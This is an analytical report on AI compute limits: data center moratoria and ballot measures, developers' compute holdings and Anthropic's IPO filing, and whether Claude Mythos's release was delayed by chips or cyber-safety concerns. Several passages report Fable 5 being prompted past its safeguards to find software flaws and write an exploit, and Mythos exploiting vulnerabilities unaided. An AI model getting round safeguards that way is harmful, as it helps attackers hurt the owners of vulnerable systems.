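The pause affects far less real capacity than the 474 GW by then in ERCOT's queue implies. When ERCOT sorted projects in September, it conditionally gave its highest status to 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW. It excluded 373 others, totaling 302.2 GW, from Batch Zero, so most of the queued capacity belonged to projects that ERCOT was not yet willing to study.

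### Other moratoria and the November ballot

On 14 July, New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year on new data centers of 50 MW or more. During the pause, the state's environmental agency will issue discretionary permits for these projects only if it had already deemed their applications complete. The pause ends when the state finishes writing environmental standards, after which projects will still need the usual local approvals, according to Coen (2026), in *New York Enacting Nation’s First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

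New York's one-year moratorium on large data centers will probably have almost no immediate effect on frontier AI. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the state has not attracted the largest sites. Large users, including data centers, had asked to connect 12 GW to its grid, compared with 474 GW in Texas. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a similar bill in April because it would have blocked a project in a town struggling after its mill closed. Legislators in 14 states have proposed such restrictions, but most of those in force are municipal, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

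Some counties and towns now impose moratoria before anyone has applied to build a data center. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month ban after developers approached its neighbours. These three measures may not remove any planned capacity, but they leave developers with fewer alternatives when another site fails.

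On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other tallies range from just under 40 to 47 measures, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia list of at least 50 for the whole year. The only exception in every tally was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

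Only about six localities voted for outright bans on data centers, although The New Republic's headline was about ten states voting to ban them. Two of the localities were Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio, where over 75 percent voted in favour. One Kansas measure puts a ten-year ban on data centers that use a lot of water. Many other measures cap a data center's power, typically at 25 MW. Meta used about 27 MW to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so a 25 MW cap allows an ordinary data center but rules out even an outdated frontier training run. The 200,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needs almost 14 times as much.

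Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes across 47 measures, an average of about 5,700 per measure. Restrictions won 77 percent of those votes, even though technology companies and their allies outspent the campaigns for these measures by about 100 to 1, according to an opposition group that Capital B cites. The electorates were small, and opponents were most likely to get a measure onto the ballot in places where a data center is an active issue, so the results show that a developer can expect to lose a local vote but not how the country as a whole would vote.

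### A site that Google gave up and one that xAI built

In 2025, Google asked Indianapolis to rezone about 468 acres in Franklin Township, on the city's southeast side, for a data center. Neighbours objected to the water and electricity it would use and to the loss of farmland. On 22 September, Google withdrew the request just before the City-County Council was due to vote, avoiding a public defeat.

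Google lost one site but had others, and has since proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior, just across the border in Wisconsin, responded with its own one-year moratorium. The moratorium doesn't apply in Hermantown, so a large data center may still be built near Superior without the city having any say over it.

xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, faster than many permit disputes are decided, so opponents had little time to act. Black-led groups, including Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green, challenged the pollution and the lack of public oversight at xAI's sites in the area. Capital B traces much of today's national opposition to their campaign.

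xAI nevertheless went on to build the even larger Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 gas turbines without permits powered it and released thousands of tons of pollutants into mainly Black communities in Mississippi. By generating its own power, xAI avoided the wait for a grid connection, and by the time opponents could contest the turbines, the cluster was already running. The most prominent local campaign in the country has not kept either site from serving a frontier developer, since Anthropic now rents capacity at both.

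The two cases differ mainly in timing. Google needed a vote before it could start, which gave residents a date to organise around, while the Memphis groups were trying to stop something that already existed.

### A national moratorium as AI safety policy

Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known supporter of a national moratorium, has proposed halting the construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. His reasons include jobs, electricity bills and the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The proposal is unlikely to become law soon. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who campaigned for a federal moratorium, a notable number for a new idea but less than a tenth of Congress. President Trump strongly supports data center construction.

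The safety argument for a ban on data center construction is that inspectors could verify compliance far more easily than with a ban on certain kinds of training. Anyone can copy software, but a gigawatt campus takes a year or more to build and is visible from space. The main weakness of local bans is that developers can move to the next state, which a national ban would prevent.

If it held, the effect on training could be very large. Suppose no new sites opened and developers could only replace old chips with better ones. Leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so with the same power a developer's capacity would grow about 1.4x a year instead of the 3x used earlier. On a logarithmic scale,

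ln 1.4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.31,

so compute would grow at 31 percent of its former rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, capability slows in the same proportion, and a milestone that was two years away would take about six and a half. A six-week pause is trivial by comparison.

That calculation assumes a ban with no gaps, but any real ban would have several. According to Cleanview, the sites already under construction in November 2026 would increase American data center capacity by almost 90 percent. If Congress exempted them, as legislators usually do, the ban would have little effect until those sites opened, probably in 2028.

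Developers could also go abroad. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that New York's one-year pause would probably push investment out of the state. A national ban would create a similar incentive to leave the country. Trump argues that restrictions would give China the lead. An American company could also train in Canada or the Gulf unless Congress restricted where it could send its chips. Supporters of a ban can reply that moving would take years because new foreign sites also need permits, turbines and transformers. That is plausible for gigawatt campuses but less so for smaller ones.

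A more serious objection is that developers would keep training at existing sites. A developer under a construction ban could protect a large run as it could in a chip shortage, by cutting experiments or service to customers. Smaller AI companies would probably suffer first, because they rent capacity. *Data Centers on the Ballot* already advises owners of approved sites that new limits mean less competition and possibly higher rents. A ban meant to restrain the largest developers could strengthen those that own capacity or have already leased it.

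This objection is weaker for the training runs that Bengio and colleagues project for 2030. Those runs would need at least four times the power of today's largest site, so a moratorium would restrict them directly. It would therefore do little to stop the next model but could greatly limit models several years away.

People who want to slow data center construction have different reasons for it, which makes their alliance awkward. New York's pause ends when the state finishes its environmental standards, and the Texas audit doesn't cover what a developer will train. People who oppose a data center because of their electricity bills may drop their objection if someone else pays. Meta recently agreed to buy 7 GW for its Hyperion site from the utility Entergy Louisiana, which claims the deal will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. If deals like this satisfy local opponents, construction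 resumes without the training becoming any safer.

### Whether opposition has delayed a frontier training run

Local opposition is not publicly known to have delayed any frontier training run. The trackers count projects, hardly any of which had a known training run planned for them. The 25 projects that opponents stopped in 2025 averaged about 190 MW each, too little to power the 200,000-chip cluster at its peak.

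Texas offers the best test so far because OpenAI's partners were still building there during the state's grid pause. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene were complete, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Kern reports that Epoch AI estimates the other two came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed that date. If that date is right, OpenAI gained about 200 MW there in the middle of the pause.

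Project Jupiter in New Mexico, with its disputed permits and gas pipeline, is a more likely candidate for a future delay. But state and federal regulators, rather than residents, caused most of its trouble, and OpenAI could move the work to another campus. Most of the projects that opponents blocked in the first half of 2026 could not have opened before 2027 at normal building speeds, so blocking them does not explain why a model was late in 2026, though it may affect later models.

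## What developers' filings and statements show about how they use compute

Developers know whether they had enough chips to start a particular training run, but even a complete record of which data centers opened on time would not show this. Developers publish little about it, though two useful exceptions are OpenAI's disclosure of its data center capacity and the accounts that Anthropic had to publish before it sold shares in November 2026.

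### How much compute the leading developers have

OpenAI reported 0.2 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI converted these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on NVIDIA's specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI used. Computing power grew about 4x a year, faster than electrical capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt.

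The conversion assumes that OpenAI counted only the power its computing equipment draws. If OpenAI also counted cooling and electrical losses, it had up to 30 percent fewer chips. The $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 provides a rough check. If its fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 400,000 to 1.7 million chips over the year, the average was about 900,000, which implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour. That is a plausible discount on the $2.40 market rent that Newkirk and colleagues used.

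Epoch AI's estimates for the other leading developers at the end of 2025 are less certain:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Its own power figures |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo and the size of one Amazon campus |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Its known data centers |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under 2 million | A guess that it uses slightly under half of Google's operating chips |
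| Meta's AI lab | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Meta owned 2.3 million, many of them for advertising and social media feeds |

OpenAI's memo puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, or 74 percent of OpenAI's, but OpenAI is a rival and may have guessed wrong. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Indian Express, which is 46 percent of OpenAI's reported bill. Both figures could be right if, as Epoch AI suggests, Anthropic expanded late in the year and its many Amazon chips are cheap but use more energy for the same work.

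OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of that year, its capacity will have grown 2.5x a year since 2025, more slowly than before. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Growth would then stay near 3x in 2026, and most of the slowdown would come in 2027, when capacity would grow 2x to 2.4x.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

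A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors can sue if it contains false statements. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It gives the total cost of compute and the cost of serving customers, from which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split:

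| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The figures for paying customers are upper limits, presumably because the cost of serving them includes some expenses other than compute. The two-thirds share left for research and development in 2026 agrees with the rough estimates of Heim and Epoch AI, but is based on much better evidence.

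The accounts don't separate final training runs, experiments and the staff's own use of Claude. Internal use could be a large item, since Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The only figure available for final training runs is an assumption by Whitfill and colleagues that these runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's compute. A tenth of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents is 170,000, not far below the 200,000 chips in the earlier example. But that is an average over time, and a developer could give a training run far more than a tenth of its chips for a few months and far less for the rest of the year.

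### Why customers notice a shortage first

Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it had in early 2026 reflected forecasts made around late 2024. Its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, which is too little time to build a data center.

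A developer in that position could move chips from research to customers, but this would quickly cut into research. In early 2026, at most 34 of every 100 Anthropic chips served paying or free users. If usage doubled and each request needed as much compute as before, serving would need 68 chips, and research would drop from 66 to 32. A developer can avoid such a cut by limiting how much each customer uses. It can impose these limits within hours and aim them at the heaviest users. Raising prices also reduces demand, but it affects everyone who pays. Heim told Scientific American that he nevertheless expects higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually.

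By April 2026, Anthropic's customers faced stricter limits and more outages, and some business clients had left for competitors, according to Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026). Yet the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers had fallen from 44 percent to at most 27 percent in a year. Anthropic therefore seems to have let customers bear much of the shortage while it protected research. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more efficient serving also lowers that share, and Anthropic could have taken chips from research for several weeks without this being visible in a six-month average.

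Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Its purchases support this claim. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at significantly higher prices than it pays under long contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That is more than half of what it spent on compute in the first six months of the year. A company is unlikely to spend that much just to impress investors with an exaggerated shortage.

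A developer can cut prices while it is still short of chips if each task needs less compute, so falling prices don't necessarily mean that a shortage has ended. In September, Anthropic said that its new Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, because of both lower prices and greater efficiency.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the missing giant model

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Altman wrote on X that the company was out of GPUs, the type of chip that NVIDIA sells for AI, and that tens of thousands more would arrive the following week. The $20 subscribers got access that week, which supports his explanation that a chip shortage caused the delay.

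Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5, released that August, than it had for GPT-4.5. Each earlier model in the series had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Another such increase would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argued that OpenAI couldn't spare the chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. He estimated that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that the run needed at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half of its GPUs to the run for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

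The earlier calculation gave 145 days for a run of this size on 200,000 H100s, or 73 days at lower precision. With 250,000 chips, the run would take 116 or 58 days, so three months is a fair middle estimate. Transformer also cites an estimate that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which would leave 280,000 chips for all research. A run on 250,000 of them would leave only 30,000 for the experiments developers need to choose a training method before they commit to such an expensive run.

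(Transformer gives a second figure of 800,000 chips, but that is for a run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, such a run would take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as You was discussing.)

A hundredfold increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4x a year, or roughly 28-fold in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Transformer reports that only xAI's Colossus was thought to have enough chips in one place for such a run, so other companies would have had to connect several sites and lose some efficiency.

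The rival explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering. For a time, this produced gains comparable to those from more pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed many people. Josh You believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead but was on hold until the returns on reasoning fell.

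A shortage of chips probably ruled out a 10²⁷ FLOP run in early 2025. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 and had more chips by then. The better returns on reinforcement learning are a more convincing explanation. The shortage may still have mattered because a very large model is expensive to run for every customer, as OpenAI had just learned with GPT-4.5.

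The chip shortage became a weaker explanation within a year. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s amounted to about 12 percent of OpenAI's computing power, compared with 40 percent of the fleet in You's estimate. By September 2026 the campus in Abilene had 618 MW, well above the peak of 340 MW that a cluster of that size needs. Reinforcement learning had also become more expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that spending on it could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, and they expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Still, You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If he is right, OpenAI will have had enough chips for at least a year before anyone completes one.

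### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's contracts differ in how easily it can leave them. Tom's Hardware compiled these terms from the October filing:

| Supplier | Amount | Whether Anthropic can cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom, leases of Google's TPU chips | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google, to 2033 | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
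| Amazon, to 2036 | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft, to 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale, to 2033 | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda, to 2034 | About $41.3 billion | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
| SpaceX, to 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
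| Google and other TPU suppliers, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Terms not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| AMD, from 2027 | Over $20 billion | Only if AMD breaks the contract, but with no fixed sum |

If the suppliers deliver, Anthropic can't easily avoid paying a total of about $475 billion under its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nscale. The Google and Amazon contracts require it to pay the minimum even if it leaves the chips idle. The SpaceX lease is the only large contract that it can cancel simply by giving notice.

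Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing. In an amendment on 2 November, it put the total at $895.4 billion, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed sums, as The National Law Review reports. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. An earlier confidential draft for investors, which Reuters saw in September, listed at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80 percent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

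The $895.4 billion is about $250 billion more than the total of the contracts in the table with stated sums or caps. Some of the difference may be long building leases, since payments run until 2045, long after the listed chip contracts end.

Only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint reports that about half of the total is due through 2030, which implies average payments of about $117 billion a year after the first year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. Its revenue will need to grow a lot to cover these payments, and Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of its customers can leave at any time.

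In 2026 Anthropic had enough money but was short of chips that suppliers could deliver immediately. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by the blog thezvi. Those holdings were nearly twice what it owed for the following year, and it had not yet sold shares to the public. The minimum payments under its Microsoft deal start only in November 2026, and AMD's first chips and more of the Broadcom capacity arrive in 2027. Anthropic could therefore sign a $900 billion commitment and still be severely short of compute that year.

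The fixed contracts also mean that Anthropic saves little money by postponing a training run. It pays for most of the chips either way.

### How much weight Anthropic's warnings deserve

Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic lists 88 over more than 90 pages. One is that it could fall behind competitors if it fails to secure enough compute or to divide its limited supply well among different kinds of work. Another is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute while developing rival models, and could cut its supply or raise their prices. These warnings describe what might happen, and would be in the filing even if Anthropic had plenty of chips.

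A statement about the past is stronger evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it has underestimated its compute needs before, and that this affected its plans to develop and release products, according to IT Masters Mag. The admission includes no dates or model names, so it can't be linked to any particular delay. In the same prospectus, the company attributes a pretraining delay of more than a month to security work, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. Investors could sue over either statement if it were false, so neither is easy to dismiss as public relations.

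### How much compute goes to safety research

Safety research also needs chips, because researchers have to run a model many times to test how it behaves, and they train experimental models to try out safeguards. The Indian Express, in its account of the September draft, reports that this work competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" but did not disclose what it spends on safety research.

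Anthropic reported that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took 6 percent of its compute for all AI research and development and 12 percent of its compute for the AI-driven part of that work. The 12 percent is a share of a smaller total, so adding the two figures or quoting the larger one alone would be misleading.

Neither figure is a share of Anthropic's total compute. If research and development took about two thirds of the total, as it did in the first half of the year, 6 percent of that is about 4 percent of the total, or roughly $14 million a week at the average spending rate for those six months. The company chose the week, which may not be typical. The result also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety, since some of that work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, also improves the product.

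The percentages do allow a rough estimate of how much safety research slows other work. Suppose Anthropic doubled its share from 6 to 12 percent of research compute. Everything else would drop from 94 to 88 percent, a loss of about 6.4 percent. If total compute triples every year,

delay = ln(94 ÷ 88) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.06 years,

or about three weeks, once. That is half the length of Anthropic's six-week pause, and the company would not have to stop a training run to do it.

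## The delayed release of Claude Mythos: compute or safety

By February 2026 Anthropic had a model far stronger than any it was selling, but the public could not use a model of that class until June. Anthropic said it needed time to build safeguards against hacking. Several analysts and its main rival suspected that it lacked the chips to serve the model to the public. In its October filing, Anthropic concedes that underestimating its compute needs has affected its release plans, but it names no model, so the filing alone can't show whether a chip shortage delayed Mythos.

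### From internal use to public release

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held a 24-hour review before wide internal use to check that the model would not damage internal systems. It had never held such a review before. It opened the first early version to staff on 24 February.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model but released it only to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That was five times the price of Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's most capable model, according to *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment*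 (2026).

In late May, Anthropic wrote that its work on safeguards was moving fast and that it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks, as Bug's *Anthropicov Mythos stiže svima* reported. On 9 June it released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. They pass certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that at least 95 percent of sessions in early use ran entirely on Fable 5.

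Mythos 5 was an update of Mythos Preview, so the public never received the April model itself. Some of the nine weeks between the two releases may have gone into improving the model, a reason for delay that has little to do with safety or a chip shortage.

### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its public release. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, and it then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a private letter of 12 June that required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because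 it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who was testing his access about once a minute, got his last reply at 9:57 that evening and then an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8.

Anthropic disputed the danger. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

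Neither a chip shortage nor a decision by Anthropic caused this suspension, so the 18 days don't count toward the delay in dispute. The suspension does show that people outside the company took the model's hacking ability seriously. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so concern about hacking may not have been the only motive for the order.

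### The case that safety caused the delay

The system card states that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview "largely due to" its cybersecurity skills. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that attackers could use the same skills, and that a small group of defenders should have them first.

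The findings included a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had triggered five million times without detecting it. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month of Glasswing, according to *Bug*.

Those figures come from Anthropic and its partners, but the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's long simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed to finish a different simulation. The institute's results support the claim that the model could attack weakly defended systems, but they don't show that it could break into any system.

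In the system card, Anthropic expressed less concern about other dangers. It judged that catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It also noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic therefore made the decision voluntarily and for one main reason. This makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they can't compare it with a written rule and a test result that triggered it.

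"Largely" leaves room for other reasons. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic has also said its motive was purely safety, but the system card supports only the weaker claim.

Anthropic's actions before the June launch are better evidence than its wording. In the month before, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, knowing this would annoy paying customers. If chips had been the only obstacle, the company would have had much less reason to do either. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason Anthropic released Fable 5 when it did.

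The classifiers serve safety, but they also protect Anthropic's revenue by stopping customers from using Fable 5's answers to train a competing model.

### Where the compute explanation came from

Several publications repeated the compute explanation in April, but it had few independent sources. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, argued that the constraint was mainly hardware and that the most important document Anthropic had published was its price list. Pouladian inferred this from public information.

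The next day Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, suggested compute as one of several motives, though he also took the security concern seriously. He explained his reasoning more fully in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. He argued that a chip serving Mythos can't serve another Claude model at the same time, so a wide release would force Anthropic to turn customers away. The problem is worst with subscribers, who pay a flat fee however much they use. Thompson added that a limited release makes it harder for Chinese developers to train cheaper models on Claude's answers, which helps Anthropic keep its prices high.

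Thompson cited users' complaints that Anthropic had made Claude worse as a sign of the shortage. Later that month, Anthropic published an engineering report that blamed the decline on three of its own mistakes, according to Fortune (2026). If the report is accurate, those complaints are poor evidence of a chip shortage. Fortune also describes outages and usage caps at peak hours, which are better evidence, although they concern the models that Anthropic was already selling.

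OpenAI then brought the theory to investors in a memo sent the week of the Mythos announcement. It claimed a growing compute advantage and suggested that a shortage may have influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that the memo cited Thompson for this. OpenAI did not claim to have inside knowledge, so its memo adds no evidence to his argument.

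OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the theory. A chip shortage at Anthropic would make OpenAI's enormous spending on data centers look wise and Anthropic's best model look less threatening. Both companies were moving toward selling shares to the public, as Quartz (2026) notes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* describes the memo as a likely response to Mythos. The memo's estimate of Anthropic's total capacity may be roughly right, but it doesn't show how much compute Mythos would have needed.

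Days after the memo, Thompson, the source of the theory, quoted Bloomberg's article about the memo in his own newsletter, though he doubted that OpenAI's advantage would decide the competition. The claim about Mythos rested only on Thompson's inference, although a reader who found the compute explanation in Stratechery, Bloomberg, Quartz and The Decoder might have counted four sources.

Only the Financial Times account relied on inside information. It cited people with knowledge of the matter who said limited compute was holding back a wider release. That account deserves more weight than the memo, but its sources were unnamed and could include employees, investors, suppliers or customers. An employee who had seen the launch plan would be a strong source. A supplier would know that Anthropic wanted more chips but perhaps not why it had withheld a particular model.

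### What the price can show

Pouladian treated the high price as a sign that Mythos Preview was too expensive to run. A rough calculation shows why a price alone can't establish that. Processing one input token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses on it. Anthropic hasn't published that number, so suppose it is a trillion. A million tokens then take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A recent AI chip that can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, running at 40 percent of that speed, would finish in 1,000 seconds. At a rent of $3.50 an hour,

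cost = (1,000 ÷ 3,600) × $3.50 ≈ $1.

Anthropic charged $25, so this example shows that the price could have included a large profit margin, or a premium for a scarce product, on top of the running cost. It doesn't show that Mythos was cheap to run, because generating output costs much more than processing input. The chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each step of output.

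A high price would also have reduced the need to keep customers out. If Anthropic was short of chips, it could have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay $125 per million output tokens and raised the price until demand matched supply. Heim observes that AI companies prefer rationing to raising prices, which weakens this objection somewhat, but Anthropic could also have limited how much each customer used. A chip shortage better explains why Anthropic kept Mythos out of flat-rate subscriptions than why a bank that paid by the token could use the model only for cybersecurity.

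Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50, which was 60 percent cheaper than Mythos Preview and only twice the price of Opus 4.8. Better hardware may explain part of the cut, because newer servers join more chips and memory into one fast system that can run very large models more cheaply. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower margin to win ordinary customers.

The ratio of prices does help to estimate how much compute a public release might have taken. Anthropic's accounts imply that in early 2026 at most 27 of every 100 chips served paying customers and at least 66 went to research and internal use. Suppose a fifth of paid use had moved to a model that needed k times as much compute as the one it replaced. Paying customers would then have needed 27 × (0.8 + 0.2k) of every 100 chips:

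| Compute per unit of use, compared with Opus | Chips for paying customers | Chips left for research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as before | 27 | 66 |
| 2 times, the price ratio in June | 32 | 61 |
| 5 times, the price ratio in April | 49 | 44 |

At the April ratio, a public release would have taken a third of the chips used for research, compared with about a twelfth at the June ratio. Compute could therefore have been a serious obstacle in April and a small one in June even if Anthropic had gained no chips.

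The April figure is probably too high, because Mythos often needs fewer tokens for the same job. In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, which measures how well a model finds information online, Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, so a task cost about the same despite the higher price. But the table leaves out new customers, and a model this famous would have attracted many.

### What Amodei said in May and October

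In May, Dario Amodei responded to the theory that Anthropic delayed Mythos's release to save compute by saying that the model used a very small part of the company's compute. This is plausible because only about 50 organisations had access, and they could use it for only one purpose. But usage would have been just as low if Anthropic had restricted access to save chips. His statement doesn't include the relevant figure, which is how much compute Mythos would have used after a public release.

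If the statement is true, it rules out one version of the theory, in which Mythos was so inefficient that even 50 customers put a heavy load on Anthropic's servers.

In October, Amodei gave a longer account on X, which Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. He wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He thought the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead over rivals as a result.

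The figure of about four months slightly overstates the wait. Fable 5 launched 105 days, or three and a half months, after the first internal use on 24 February, and Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing and finishing the model anyway. If 7 April was the earliest realistic date for a public release, the delay was 63 days.

Amodei was replying to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI during a dispute over Anthropic's lobbying, and he listed the wait among nine decisions that he said had cost the company money. A decision that loses money is usually good evidence of a sincere motive, but the wait is weaker evidence because Anthropic may not have had the chips to release the model earlier, in which case it would have lost its lead anyway.

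### Why the June date fits both explanations

In May, Anthropic leased capacity at the Colossus site from SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The lease gave Anthropic about 300 MW and 220,000 chips.

The chips were already running, and if OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW is right, they added about a fifth to the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In the example above, the added capacity would have covered almost all of the extra load from a public release at the April ratio, and four times the extra load at the June ratio.

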